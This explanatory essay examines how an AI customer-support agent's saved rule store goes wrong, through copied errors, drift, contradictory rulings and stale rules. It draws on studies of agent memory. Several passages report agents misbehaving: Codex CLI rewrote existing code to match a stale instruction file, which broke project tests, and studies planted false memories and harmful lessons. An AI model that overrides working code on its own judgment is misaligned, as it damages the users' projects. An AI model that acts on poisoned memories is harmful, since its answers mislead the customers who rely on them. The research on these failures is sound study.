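An error becomes harder to spot when it spreads to another data store. Suppose the shop's rule store contains a mistaken rule to refund late returns on request. The agent follows it in many conversations, and a drafting tool turns those conversations into a help article. When the agent later searches for the returns policy, it retrieves both the rule and the article. The policy looks well supported because the two match, but both come from the same approved refund for one kettle.

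Some numbers show how much this can mislead. Suppose that refunding and refusing are equally likely to be the right policy before anyone looks, and that each source is right 95% of the time. If two independent sources both say to refund, the chance that they are wrong is:

0.05² / (0.05² + 0.95²) ≈ 0.3%

If the article was copied from the rule, the chance is still 5%. A reader who treats the rule and the article as independent sources underestimates the risk by a factor of about 18.

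*MemDoctor* (2026) tested how wrong values planted in an agent's memory affected its answers. The errors raised the failure rate by 68 percentage points when the agent had no other evidence, but by only 10 points when other records or images still supported the right answer. An article copied from a wrong rule gives no such protection, and it may outweigh a correct record that the agent also finds.

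The full chain is an inference, though part of it has support because one retailer updated its public help centre with drafts from Sierra's product. But those drafts come from conversations that human representatives resolved, and none of these sources documents a real wrong ruling entering a second data store and returning to the agent. A company could block the last step by linking each article to the rulings behind it, so that its software counts an article and its source as one piece of evidence.

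### Isn't one shared mistake easier to fix?

A reasonable objection is that correcting a shared rule fixes every later case, while scattered human errors are hard to find and correcting one helps only one customer. On average, this advantage can be very large.

A shop with 40 late returns a week handles 2,080 in a year. If supervisors decide each one and err 5% of the time, they make 104 mistakes. If people notice 1% of these, the shop corrects about one. The shop could instead use one rule and correct it as soon as somebody notices a wrong use. If that rule is wrong in every case, the expected number of wrong uses in the year is (1 − (1 − *d*)<sup>2080</sup>) / *d*, where *d* is the chance that somebody notices any given wrong use.

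| Chance of noticing each wrong use | Wrong uses in a year if the rule is wrong | Average if 5% of rules are wrong | Share of rules that can be wrong before supervisors do better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 5 | All of them |
| 0.1% | 875 | 44 | 12% |
| 0.01% | 1,878 | 94 | 5.5% |

If the shop has a 1% chance of noticing each wrong use of a rule, the objection is right by a wide margin. Even a rule certain to be wrong would cause about 100 mistakes before the shop replaced it, slightly fewer than the supervisors make in a year. With a 0.01% chance, the advantage nearly disappears. A rule that extends one ruling to many cases is also probably wrong more often than a single decision, because the supervisor who judged the kettle never considered the toaster. If 12% of such rules are wrong, a shop that notices one wrong use in a thousand does no better with rules than with its supervisors.

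The calculation also assumes that the first person to notice a mistake realises that the rule caused it. A support worker may treat a complaint as one customer's bad luck, apologise and pay. If the shop checks the rule only after three complaints, the expected number of wrong uses triples.

Past cases need fixing as well. If the agent recorded which rule it used in each case, the shop can find every customer it wrongly refused and refund them, which it could hardly do for scattered human errors. But the shop can't easily recover undeserved refunds, and files that an agent deleted under a bad permission may be gone for good.

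A wrong answer is harder to correct once it has been copied. *When Errors Become Memories* (2026) found that errors lasted across several turns of a conversation mainly through memory updates, and that some stayed in memory without appearing in any answer. Repairing the memory worked better than repairing the conversation alone, but only repairing both nearly ended the spread. The shop would need to correct its help articles and saved conversations as well as the rule.

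Software can find bad entries automatically only if it has a reliable way to recognise them. Xiong and colleagues deleted memories that had led to poor results. When they judged results against the correct answers, all three agents improved, and the network agent's score rose from 63.3% to 67.7%. When a model judged the results, the same agent's score fell from 60.7% to 53.1%, because a poor judge can delete useful memories and keep harmful ones. A shared rule is easy to fix once somebody knows it is wrong, but the supervisor who would recognise the mistake no longer sees the cases.

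## How can separately reasonable rulings add up to a policy nobody chose?

Every ruling in the online shop's rule store can be defensible while the store as a whole amounts to a returns policy that the owner would never have approved. Drift is this gradual movement of a whole set of standing rules away from what its owners would have chosen. An owner who reads the rules one at a time may find nothing to object to, so drift is easier to spot by asking what the shop now does with a faulty toaster on day 60, and whether the owner is happy with that.

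If the owner is happy with the policy, it has not drifted, even if it has changed a great deal. A policy can drift even when prices, products and customers stay the same.

Separately reasonable rulings can add up to a policy nobody chose in at least four ways. An agent can widen a rule through a series of similar cases, the order of cases can determine the resulting rule, a model can rewrite rules until their conditions disappear, and several people can give answers that are inconsistent when combined. Experiments on agents provide good evidence for the problem with rewriting and some evidence for the problem with order. Support for the other two comes mainly from arithmetic, logic and the experience of courts. None of this evidence comes from the rule store of a deployed agent.

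### From day 30 to day 60 in ten steps

Suppose that, after the kettle refund on day 33, the agent treats a faulty item as similar to an earlier refund if it comes back no more than three days later than that one did. It refunds similar items without asking and saves each refund as a new example. After *n* steps, the latest day on which it pays can be as late as:

Limit = 30 + 3*n*

The kettle was the first step. The agent could next refund a blender on day 36 and an iron on day 39, and at the tenth step it would refund the toaster on day 60. The return window would have doubled, with a person having decided only the first step. Each comparison would be reasonable, because a return on day 60 is much like one on day 57. Asking a supervisor about every step might not help much either, if the question were always whether the new return is like the last one.

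Real returns don't arrive in such a convenient order, but the limit may still move quickly. Suppose the shop gets 40 faulty late returns a week, spread evenly over days 31 to 60. About one in ten falls in the three days after the current limit, and each of those moves the limit by two days on average, so the limit advances by about a fifth of a day per return. Getting from day 33 to day 60 takes about 150 returns, allowing for slower progress over the last few days, so the return window doubles in less than four weeks.

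The limit widens only if the agent's own refunds count as examples. If only the supervisor's rulings count, the limit stays at day 36 and the agent has to ask about anything later. The agents that Xiong and colleagues tested did copy their own stored work, which supports each individual step. But the researchers didn't measure whether a limit widened over time, so the widening is an inference.

### The case that happens to come first

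The order in which cases arrive can matter as much as how similar they are. Suppose the supervisor would refund faulty items up to day 45 and refuse them after that. For each new return, the agent copies the decision on the earlier return with the closest day number, if the two numbers are within 15 of each other. Otherwise it asks the supervisor. Three faulty items come back, on days 33, 47 and 60.

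| Item returned on | Supervisor's own view | If the items arrive in the order 33, 47, 60 | If they arrive in the order 60, 47, 33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 33 | Refund | Refund, by the supervisor | Refuse, copied from day 47 |
| Day 47 | Refuse | Refund, copied from day 33 | Refuse, copied from day 60 |
| Day 60 | Refuse | Refund, copied from day 47 | Refuse, by the supervisor |

In each version, the agent asks the supervisor one question and gets a correct answer, yet all three customers get refunds in one version and none do in the other. If the agent copied only the supervisor's own decisions, it would ask about both day 33 and day 60 in either order, and only the day 47 item would still depend on luck.

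Courts have a similar problem because they generally follow earlier decisions. In *Path Dependence in the Law* (2001), Hathaway distinguishes three ways a legal rule can depend on the path that led to it. With increasing returns, each decision makes it more likely that the next will take a similar form. In evolutionary path dependence, the law changes in bursts, but its history limits what it can become. With sequencing, the order in which courts consider competing alternatives affects the result, and the refund table is a small example. Hathaway concludes that courts should consider relaxing their duty to follow precedent where path dependence is likely to be especially harmful. The shop's agent probably needs this advice more than a court does, because a judge can at least explain why an earlier case was different.

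Some evidence suggests that agents are sensitive to how their experience arrives. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* compared memories that a model wrote in a single pass with memories it built up in batches from the same records. On simulated household tasks, agents with the batch-built memories scored 17 to 38 percentage points lower. Batches that mixed different kinds of task also produced worse memories than batches of one kind. However, working in batches adds rewriting as well as imposing an order, so the comparison with a single pass doesn't show how much order matters by itself.

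### Do cases make bad rules?

Schauer argues in *Do Cases Make Bad Law?* (2006) that having a real dispute in front of them may mislead judges more than it helps them, though lawyers often praise judge-made law because real disputes show judges how a rule would affect actual people. A judge who states a rule is deciding a whole class of future cases, and so has to estimate what that class looks like. Psychologists have found that people overestimate how typical a vivid, recent example is. Just after a hurricane, for instance, they overestimate the chance of another in the next ten years. A first example also pulls later estimates towards it, even when people know about the effect, and draws attention to whichever features it happens to have.

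Having to decide the case makes the problem worse, because the judge wants the right result for the people in court and tends to announce the rule that leads most directly to it.

One of Schauer's examples is *New York Times v. Sullivan*, a libel case that the US Supreme Court decided in 1964. A powerful Alabama official had sued in a state where juries were using libel verdicts to punish supporters of the civil rights movement. The Court responded with a rule that makes it very hard for public officials to win libel suits, and no other country adopted it in the following forty years. Schauer argues that the same judges would almost certainly have written a different rule if somebody had simply asked them for one about public figures, though he doesn't claim that the rule they wrote was wrong.

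The cases that reach a judge are also unusual, because people tend to settle when the law is clear and go to court mostly when it is uncertain. Escalation selects cases too. Suppose 20 of the shop's last 100 late returns were faulty. The agent refused all 100 and escalated the ten whose customers objected, eight of which were faulty. "Refund late returns" would have been right for eight of the ten cases the supervisor saw, but for only 20 of the full 100.

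Schauer's psychological evidence is about individual judgements, such as how reliable a neighbour's make of car is. He argues that the experiments already account for the useful information in an example, so the distortion they find is a net effect. This is a fair point, but it doesn't show how much worse the resulting rules are than rules made some other way. He accepts that only a systematic comparison could settle that.

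Rachlinski, in *Bottom-Up versus Top-Down Lawmaking* (2006), thinks neither building rules from cases nor writing general rules first is better overall. General rules also go wrong, because legislators don't foresee how people will use them. The US Congress wrote the RICO statute to fight the mafia, but litigants later used it against tobacco companies and anti-abortion protesters. Congress aimed the alternative minimum tax at a few wealthy people who paid no tax, but it became a major source of revenue. The shop's 30-day window has the same weakness, since whoever wrote it probably wasn't thinking about a kettle that breaks on day 32. Rachlinski also argues that working from cases makes simple rules easier to reach.

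Concrete detail can help people reason, at least when they are checking a rule they already have. Rachlinski describes a puzzle in which people see cards marked E, F, 3 and 8 and must choose which two to turn over to test whether every card with a vowel has an odd number on the back. Fewer than a quarter correctly choose E and 8. About three quarters get it right when the same puzzle asks whom to check for under-age drinking in a bar. The supervisor, however, has to choose a rule, which the puzzle doesn't test.

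Sherwin gives the most useful reply for the shop in *Judges as Rulemakers* (2006). She accepts that cases bias judges but thinks the courts have a partial cure. Before deciding, judges read earlier decisions and look for similar facts, which reminds them that the case in front of them is one of many. Courts can also wait until several cases have supported a rule before treating it as binding. Sherwin says she has no data, though the argument is plausible.

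The supervisor who approves a refund between two other tasks has none of this help. Nobody has presented the other side's argument, and the agent shows only the kettle return, with no earlier returns. Schauer's criticism therefore seems to apply more strongly to saved rulings than to courts. The agent could easily show the supervisor five recent late returns alongside the kettle, including some from customers who didn't object.

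### Rewriting rules until their conditions disappear

Rule stores grow, and agents follow long instruction files less well, so an obvious response is to have a model tidy up. Suppose the shop's store contains these rules:

- Refund faulty items up to three days late.
- Refund items damaged in delivery until day 45.
- Send missing parts at any time.

A model asked to shorten these rules might write "Be flexible about late returns when the customer has a good reason." That is a decent summary, but it also covers a customer who went on holiday and then changed their mind about a lamp. None of the original rules would have helped that customer.

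In *Agentic Context Engineering*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) describe an extreme case that they call context collapse. They tested an agent on simulated chores with apps such as email, using Dynamic Cheatsheet, a method in which a model rewrites all of its accumulated notes after each task. After 60 steps, the notes contained 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model cut the notes to 122 tokens and the agent's accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it scored without notes.

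This was a single case study, and such a collapse may be uncommon. Dynamic Cheatsheet still averaged 51.9% across the whole benchmark, compared with 42.4% without notes. A shop would probably notice if its rules shrank to a paragraph overnight, but a slower loss would be harder to catch. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which models repeatedly tried to improve the instructions for writing software tests and kept producing generic ones such as "Create unit tests to ensure methods behave as expected".

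The proposed remedy is to keep the notes as separate entries, each with an identifier and a count of how often it helped or did harm. One model draws lessons from finished tasks, and another turns them into short new entries. Ordinary software then adds these to the list and removes near-duplicates, so no model ever rewrites the whole list. The agent averaged 70.3% with this method, 56.9% when the model rewrote everything, and 53.3% with no notes, so most of the benefit came from leaving the old entries alone.

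Keeping entries separate also limited the damage from bad ones. On a test of labelling financial documents, deliberately harmful lessons at every fifth step lowered accuracy only from 78.3% to 76.1%. Harmful lessons at every step lowered it to 66.7%, below the 70.7% the model scored without notes.

But itemised notes don't end the problem. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* tested this method and six others in 2026, and each declined from its peak in at least one setting. The clearest experiment used 19 visual puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve without memory. A model updated the memory after each puzzle, with the correct solutions available throughout. By the tenth round, GPT-5.4 solved only ten of the 19. When the model instead wrote the memory from all the solutions at once, GPT-5.4 still solved all 19 after 50 rounds.

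Stronger models that managed their own memory also improved at first and then declined. GPT-5.5 scored 78% without memory. Over 400 steps with memory, it peaked at 80% and then fell to 68%. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40% to 58% and then fell to 48%, which was still better than its score without memory.

To find out which part of the process caused the damage, the researchers restricted what the model could see and change. The table gives GPT-5.4's accuracy on puzzles after 400 steps.

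| What the model could do with its memory | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rewrite existing entries | 43.2% |
| Only add entries, with the earlier ones visible | 50.0% |
| Add and delete entries, but not edit them | 64.0% |
| Only add entries, with the earlier ones hidden | 70.0% |
| Keep the raw records and write no lessons | 76.6% |

The paper calls rewriting the most damaging single step, but its figures suggest that seeing earlier entries did more harm, at least in this test. Switching from rewriting to only adding entries gained about seven points, and hiding the earlier entries gained another 20. Being able to delete entries also helped, so pruning a rule store may be useful.

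Sherwin thinks that earlier decisions improve a judge's rules. This result is probably compatible with that view, because judges read the facts of earlier cases, whereas the model read its own summaries and carried their errors forward. The model also scored highest when it used the raw records, which supports this explanation. The size of the effect may differ for returns policies, which often lack the definite answers that puzzles have.

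Rewriting can also make an agent's memory much easier to use, even when the rewrite contains mistakes. In *Can an LLM dream?* (2026), an agent with a text memory had a final recall of 14% without a rewrite and 76% with a clean one. Recall was still 60% when the researchers corrupted details at a rate of 40%, the highest they tried. But an agent can remember that the shop sometimes refunds late returns and still forget that the item must be faulty.

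### Three supervisors and a contradiction

Even a perfectly preserved list can contain rules from people who disagree. When two rules conflict, Decision Context, the system from Vahdat and Vaezipoor, first tries the rule of the person using the agent. If that doesn't settle the conflict, it tries the majority of corrections, and if that fails too, it applies neither rule.

The first step works well for personal preferences, since two analysts who measure revenue differently each get the reports they want. But a shop's customers haven't made any of its rules, so the majority decides between supervisors.

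Vahdat and Vaezipoor didn't test these three steps separately. The full system scored 100% on the scenarios labelled "conflict" and "3user", but so did two earlier versions that lacked the steps. Their benchmark also has no category for questions that depend on each other, where majorities can go badly wrong.

Suppose the shop refunds a late return only if the item is faulty and the customer has a good excuse. Customers keep returning headphones with worn-out batteries, and some of them are late because they were in hospital. Three supervisors consider whether a worn-out battery counts as a fault and whether a hospital stay is a good excuse.

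| | Is a worn-out battery a fault? | Is a hospital stay a good excuse? | Refund if both apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Supervisor B | Yes | No | No |
| Supervisor C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each supervisor is consistent and follows the policy. The majority answers contradict it, because most supervisors accept the fault and most accept the excuse, but most refuse the refund. An agent will pay if it retrieves the rulings on batteries and hospital stays, but not if it retrieves the ruling on the refund. The result could depend on how a customer words the message. Decision Context's option of applying neither rule wouldn't help, since every question has a clear majority.

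The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager described this problem in courts with several judges, where it is known as the doctrinal paradox. It doesn't require strange opinions. If each supervisor independently answers yes to each of the first two questions with probability *p*, the chance of a contradiction is:

6*p*<sup>4</sup>(1 − *p*)<sup>2</sup>

The rate is about 9% when *p* is one half, 13% when it is two thirds, and 4% when it is 0.9. Real supervisors share training and habits, so their answers won't be independent, and the true rate could be higher or lower.

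A better voting system can't remove the problem entirely. In 2002, Christian List and Philip Pettit proved a general theorem about groups that judge two claims and whether both are true. No method can always produce a complete and consistent set of group judgements if it accepts any consistent set of individual opinions, gives everyone equal weight, and settles each question in the same way, using only the answers to that question.

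The shop therefore has to give something up. It can let one supervisor decide all three questions, which is consistent but ignores the other two supervisors. It can vote only on the battery and the hospital stay and use the policy to decide the refund, but it would then pay a refund that two of its three supervisors oppose. Or it can leave one of the questions open and have the agent ask each time, which takes staff time.

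The contradiction can appear without any vote, because an agent usually sends each question to one person. On Monday, supervisor B rules that a worn-out battery is a fault. On Tuesday, C rules that a hospital stay is a good excuse. On Wednesday, the agent asks B about a customer who has both a worn-out battery and a hospital stay, but doesn't mention C's ruling, and B refuses the refund. None of the three answers is careless, and all of them go into the store.

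Reviewing the rules one at a time or in pairs wouldn't reveal this, because any two of the three rulings are compatible with the policy. A store of 200 rules has 19,900 pairs and about 1.3 million groups of three. Software could skip most of these combinations because their rules are unrelated, but it would still have to detect that a ruling about batteries and one about hospitals can apply to the same parcel.

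## What happens when circumstances change and the rule has no expiry date?

Rules that never contradict each other can still go wrong when circumstances change. Suppose the supervisor approved the kettle refund because the manufacturer would reimburse the shop, and in March the manufacturer ends that scheme. The rule "Refund faulty items even after the return window closes" was right when the software saved it, but now each faulty kettle returned late costs the shop $40. The rule is now stale, although nobody at the shop made a mistake. The manufacturer's email went to the purchasing department and didn't mention returns, so nobody connected it with the rule. Because the rule has no expiry date, the agent will keep paying these refunds until somebody makes that connection.

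### How fast a rule store decays

Suppose that 10% of the rules that are right at the start of a quarter go stale during it. The share still right after *n* quarters is 0.9<sup>*n*</sup>, so for rules made two years ago it is:

0.9<sup>8</sup> ≈ 0.43

Only 43% of those rules are still right, and half had gone stale after about 20 months.

New rules hide some of this decay. If the shop adds ten rules at the start of every quarter and never deletes any, the number of right rules after *n* quarters is:

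10 × (0.9 + 0.9<sup>2</sup> + … + 0.9<sup>*n*</sup>) = 90 × (1 − 0.9<sup>*n*</sup>)

| Time since the first rule | Rules in the store | Still right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 40 | 31 | 77% |
| 2 years | 80 | 51 | 64% |
| 5 years | 200 | 79 | 40% |
| 10 years | 400 | 89 | 22% |

The rule store never holds more than 90 correct rules at the end of a quarter, however many years the shop keeps adding to it. Eventually, almost as many rules become outdated each quarter as the shop adds.

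The 10% is invented. Economists have estimated how quickly firms lose production know-how, but estimating a comparable rate for agents' rule stores would require tracking the same rules over time. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, collect related figures for coding agents' instruction files. In 441 company repositories, 73.8% of these files had never changed after they were first saved. An automatic check of 356 public repositories found that 23% had instruction files referring to code that no longer existed. Some of the unchanged files may be new or still correct, so neither figure gives a rate of decay.

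Using a single rate for all rules is also too simple. If half of the shop's rules go stale at 1% a quarter and the other half at 19%, the average starts at 10%, but 55% of the rules are still right after two years. Most of the survivors are durable because the fragile rules tend to fail early. A shop that sees few failures among its old rules shouldn't assume that its new ones will last as long.

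### How often should someone review a rule?

Frequent reviews use up supervisors' time, while rare ones leave stale rules in place for longer. A simple formula balances these costs, using four quantities:

- *c* is the cost of reviewing one rule once.
- *λ* is the rate at which a right rule goes stale, so the chance that it does so in a short time *t* is about *λt*.
- *k* is the weekly cost of leaving a stale rule in use.
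- *T* is the number of weeks between reviews.

Reviews cost *c*/*T* a week. The chance that a rule goes stale between two reviews is about *λT*. On average this happens halfway through the interval, so the agent uses the stale rule for *T*/2 weeks, at a cost of *kT*/2. Multiplying this by *λT* and dividing by *T* gives an expected weekly loss of *kλT*/2. The total weekly cost is:

*C*(*T*) = *c*/*T* + *kλT*/2

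The cost is lowest where its derivative is zero:

−*c*/*T*<sup>2</sup> + *kλ*/2 = 0, so *T* = √(2*c*/(*kλ*))

Suppose a review takes a supervisor half an hour and costs $20. A 10% chance of going stale in a 13-week quarter gives *λ* = −ln(0.9)/13, or about 0.0081 a week. If the stale refund rule causes two wrong refunds of $40 a week, *k* is $80, and:

*T* = √(2 × 20 / (80 × 0.0081)) ≈ 7.9 weeks

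At this interval, reviews and stale refunds together cost about $5.10 a week. That total would be $5.75 with quarterly reviews and about $15 with yearly ones. Without reviews, it would eventually approach $80.

The best interval varies enormously between rules, even when every review costs $20.

| Rule | Chance of going stale in a quarter | Weekly cost while stale | Best interval |
|---|---|---|---|
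| Refund faulty items after the window closes | 10% | $80 | 8 weeks |
| Write "USD" next to amounts | 1% | $1 | 4.4 years |
| Change suppliers' bank details on request | 10% | $2,000 | 11 days |

If the agent changes bank details only once a month, an 11-day interval would mean reviewing the rule more often than the agent uses it. It would take less work for the agent to ask every time, so the shop shouldn't have this standing rule.

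The formula assumes that *λT* is small, that both rates stay constant, and that nobody notices a stale rule between reviews. Its least realistic assumption is that reviewers recognise every stale rule and fix it immediately. A supervisor who doesn't know about the manufacturer's email will approve the refund rule again, no matter how often they review it. Rough estimates of the costs are good enough. If the shop overestimates *k* by a factor of four, it reviews the rule twice as often as it should, but the total cost rises by only 25%.

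With 200 rules like the refund rule, the shop would need about 25 reviews a week, or 13 hours of supervisors' time. It would save much of that time if its agent could recognise stale rules by itself.

### Can an agent tell the old version from the new one?

In the easiest case, the store contains both the old and new versions of a fact. Suppose the shop extends its return window and the store now contains "The return window is 30 days" and "The return window is 45 days". A search by meaning finds both because they differ by only one number.

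Yadav (2026), in *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory*, found that the embeddings of contradictory statements were slightly more similar on average than those of paraphrases, so software can't use similarity to tell an update from a repetition. Yadav then tested a small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, on four sets of 20 to 30 invented changes, such as a timeout that went from 1,800 to 3,600 seconds. With ordinary retrieval and no option to decline, the model gave the outdated value in 15% to 40% of cases.

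Yadav's remedy is software that applies a fixed rule. When two statements have the same subject and relation but different values, the software retires the older one. This cut the errors to between 0% and 3%. However, Yadav makes the software, and the test sentences followed templates. On messier sentences, the share of facts the software extracted correctly fell from about 97% to 44%.

*StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) used 468 real facts that had changed, such as which team a cyclist rides for. Search by similarity ranked an outdated version first for 53% of them. Sorting the top two results by date put the current version first for 93%, but it left the outdated version in the text the model read. One of the two models tested gave worse answers after this sorting.

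An outdated statement can mislead a model even when the current one is also present. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) gave two models four numbered statements and told them that higher numbers were newer. Both models answered all 74 questions correctly when the four statements were the current fact and three unrelated ones. When the researchers replaced one unrelated statement with the outdated version of the fact, accuracy fell to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and 87.8% for the newer and larger Qwen3-14B, and every wrong answer was the outdated one.

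These models were also more likely to favor the old version because the invented updates often contradicted common knowledge, for example by crediting *The Marriage of Figaro* to Thomas Kyd instead of Beaumarchais. A shop's return window isn't common knowledge, so the effect may be smaller there. Both models are also small by current standards. Still, removing the old entry seems clearly safer than adding a new one and relying on the model to choose between them.

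### Changes that nobody states

The manufacturer's email is a harder case because it doesn't mention the refund rule. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 400 cases like this, in which new information makes an earlier statement out of date without referring to it. In one example, a user says they cycle to work every day and months later mentions a broken leg. The two statements don't contradict each other, but an assistant that remembers both shouldn't suggest a bike route while the leg is broken.

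Half of the scenarios change the same fact indirectly, as when someone who lived in Seattle sets up utilities in a new Portland apartment. In the other half, a change in one fact undermines a different one, as the broken leg does. The researchers buried both statements in conversation histories of up to 150,000 tokens and asked three questions about each scenario. The first was whether the old fact still held. The second presupposed that it did, as in a request for a maintenance plan for the bike the user rides daily. The third was an ordinary request, such as one for a commuting plan, that depended on the change without mentioning it.

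The table shows the share of correct answers, averaged over both kinds of change. LightMem is an existing memory system, and CUPMem is the researchers' own prototype. Both use GPT-4o-mini, an old model that scored 8.7% overall by itself.

| System | Direct question | Question that assumes the old fact | Ordinary request | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.5% | 22.0% | 63.0% | 55.2% |
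| Qwen3.5-27B | 59.0% | 3.8% | 31.0% | 31.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0% | 2.0% | 23.0% | 15.7% |
| LightMem | 37.0% | 0.8% | 15.5% | 17.8% |
| CUPMem | 90.0% | 76.5% | 37.5% | 68.0% |

Results were weakest on questions that assumed the old fact. This matters for the shop because a customer will probably write "You refund faulty items after 30 days, so please refund my kettle" rather than ask whether the policy still holds.

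LightMem retrieved the new evidence for 67.8% of the ordinary requests but still failed 78.6% of those, so search wasn't its main problem. When new evidence arrived, LightMem often found the old entry that the evidence undermined, but it flagged only 3.3% of these old entries as needing an update. CUPMem checks more carefully whether old entries need updating. When it stores something new, it also searches for entries that the change might affect indirectly and marks them as stale or unresolved.

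The scenarios come from private life, and Chao and colleagues rejected any whose conflict was too obvious, so the scores don't show how often agents miss changes at work. Labs have since released much stronger models, and later methods also do better. Sun and He (2026), in *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not*, had software check each drafted answer against every fact that had changed, including facts the draft didn't mention. This method scored 73.6% on the full benchmark, compared with 68.6% for their previous version. Xiong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, adapted the harder half of the benchmark into episodes in which an agent leaves a team and returns after things have changed. With Gemini 3 Flash, their method scored 89% and the best simpler method scored 70%, but these figures aren't comparable with the original table because the format is different.

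### Noticing the conflict and following the rule anyway

Recent coding agents can notice a stale instruction and still follow it. Xu and Wu built 40 small Python projects whose instruction files specified one convention while all the existing code used another. For example, the file might specify "print" for reporting messages in a project that had moved to a logging tool. Claude Code (with Claude Sonnet 5.5) and Codex CLI (with GPT-6 Sol) each added a feature to every project.

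The agents followed the stale file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but usually followed the file anyway. Codex CLI rewrote existing code to match the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and the projects' own tests then failed in 17 of those.

Xu and Wu attribute this to how the agents receive each source. The file arrives as an instruction and the code as the output of a tool. Developers train models to prioritize instructions over tool output so that text hidden in a web page can't take control of an agent. The shop's refund rule would have the same advantage over the manufacturer's email if the agent found that email with a search tool. The wording that makes agents follow human corrections reliably also makes them less likely to abandon those corrections when later evidence contradicts them.

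Adding a sentence that told the agents to follow the existing code when it disagreed with the documentation raised the share of choices that matched the code from 4.2% to 91.4%. But the documentation was the outdated source in every project. Teams sometimes write down a new convention before they change the code, and the same sentence would then make agents keep the old convention.

An agent could instead check where a rule came from. In *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, Nakayashiki (2026) gave agents six one-line memories and let them look up the sources of two. One memory warned against reusing a discount, but a newer record had withdrawn the warning. In the main run of six models, agents looked up the warning's source in 20% of episodes and followed the stale warning in 77%. When the experimenters used one of the two lookups to show agents the right source, 145 of 150 decisions matched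 the current record, compared with 34 of 150 before. Ten more models showed the same pattern.

The agents evidently could use the new record but rarely looked for it, because the warning made the matter seem settled. This failure is easier to fix than a failure of reasoning. In a similar test, adding an instruction to prefer checking memories that limit a possible action raised the share of correct decisions by 89 points. The advice suited that test because the stale memory was a limit, but it would not single out the shop's stale rule, which is a permission.

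### Marking everything that depended on the old fact

If the shop had recorded that its refund rule depends on the manufacturer's scheme, software could flag the rule when the scheme ends. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, describe a system that does this. It stores memories as a network whose links show which entries support others and which an agent used in a decision. When new evidence arrives, a language model identifies the entries that the evidence directly replaces. Ordinary software then follows the links from those entries and gives each entry it reaches a new state.

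| Entry in the shop's store | State after the scheme ends | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| The manufacturer reimburses us for faulty kettles | Superseded | Newer evidence has replaced it |
| Refund faulty kettles after the window closes | Needs verification | The agent can still retrieve it, with lower priority |
| We refunded the customer on day 33 | Historical only | It mainly serves questions about the past |
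| The return window starts on delivery | Active | No change |

The software follows links and ignores similarity, so an entry about kettle deliveries stays active even though it resembles the superseded one. The software also keeps the superseded text, so if a customer disputes a February refund, the shop can still find the rule that applied then.

The idea goes back to Jon Doyle's *A Truth Maintenance System* (1979), which describes a program that stores each belief with its justifications and labels it "in" or "out". A justification can require some beliefs to be in and others to be out, so the refund rule might hold as long as "the kettle is faulty" is in and "the manufacturer has ended its scheme" is out. When the second belief changes to "in", the program automatically relabels the refund rule and every belief that depends on it.

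Doyle's program keeps a belief if another justification still supports it. If consumer law also required the shop to refund the kettle, the rule would survive the end of the scheme. PACMI's published algorithm doesn't look for a second justification, so it would mark the rule "needs verification" anyway. That mistake is tolerable because the mark leads to a check and doesn't delete the rule.

PACMI answered 99% of 300 test questions correctly, compared with 90% for the strongest alternative. Wang and colleagues acknowledge the limits of this result, calling their benchmark "diagnostic rather than naturalistic". They supplied the links, and each of the 100 cases had six memories with the same two-step chain. When they switched off the step that follows links, errors rose only from 3 to 11, which could be due to chance. The model's input usually included the new evidence anyway, because it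 had room for five entries and there were only six old ones.

The evidence against the alternative, rewriting old entries in place, is clearer. A version that did this answered only 42% of the questions about the past correctly, while PACMI answered all of them correctly. For a shop, though, the main obstacle is getting the links at all. The supervisor would have to mention the manufacturer's scheme, and the software would have to save it, at the point when reasons are most often lost.

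### How Copilot checks and deletes its memories

GitHub's Copilot Memory automatically deletes stored facts and also checks them against the code they cite. The agent reads the cited lines in the current branch, the version of the code it is working on, and GitHub states that Copilot uses only the facts that pass this check. In GitHub's tests, Copilot Memory helped developers merge more of the agent's work.

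If the code contradicts a memory, the software encourages the agent to store a corrected version. If the citations are still accurate and the memory is useful, it encourages the agent to store it again, which refreshes its date. GitHub considered a separate service to clean up the whole store, but chose these checks because they need only a few quick reads and add no significant delay.

Copilot deletes any memory entry that goes unused for 28 days. According to the documentation, the timer "may reset" when Copilot successfully validates and uses the entry, so a reset isn't guaranteed. When GitHub (2026) launched the public preview in January, its notice mentioned automatic expiry after 28 days but not renewal. In May, GitHub (2026) let administrators switch memory off for a repository. This stops Copilot from reading or storing facts there but doesn't delete existing ones, so an administrator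 who wants to remove a bad fact still has to delete it or wait for it to expire.

GitHub tested the checks by planting false memories that contradicted the code and cited irrelevant or nonexistent lines. It reports that agents checked the citations, found the contradictions and corrected the memories in every test case. This is encouraging, and a more direct test of bad entries than the makers of the other products describe. But GitHub doesn't give the number of cases, and a citation to a nonexistent line is about the easiest error to catch. A harder test would use memories that cite real code supporting only part of the claim.

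The check is also weaker for personal preferences, the entries that most resemble human rulings. Copilot may store a preference with a quotation from the user, and it uses its "best judgment" to decide whether the preference still applies. The quotation can't show that the user still holds the preference they once stated.

### Why popular rules never expire

Renewal by use works well for facts that agents can check against the code. An agent that uses a fact about version numbers has just reread the relevant lines, so each renewal is based on current evidence. Unused facts expire, and if Copilot deletes a useful one, an agent can find it again in the code.

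Suppose the shop copies the timer for its refund rules but has nothing for the agent to check. If the agent uses a rule at random times, *u* times a week on average, and the software deletes the rule after four weeks without use, the rule's expected life in weeks is:

*L* = (e<sup>4*u*</sup> − 1)/*u*

| Average use | Expected life |
|---|---|
| Once every four weeks | 7 weeks |
| Once every two weeks | 13 weeks |
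| Once a week | 1 year |
| Twice a week | 29 years |

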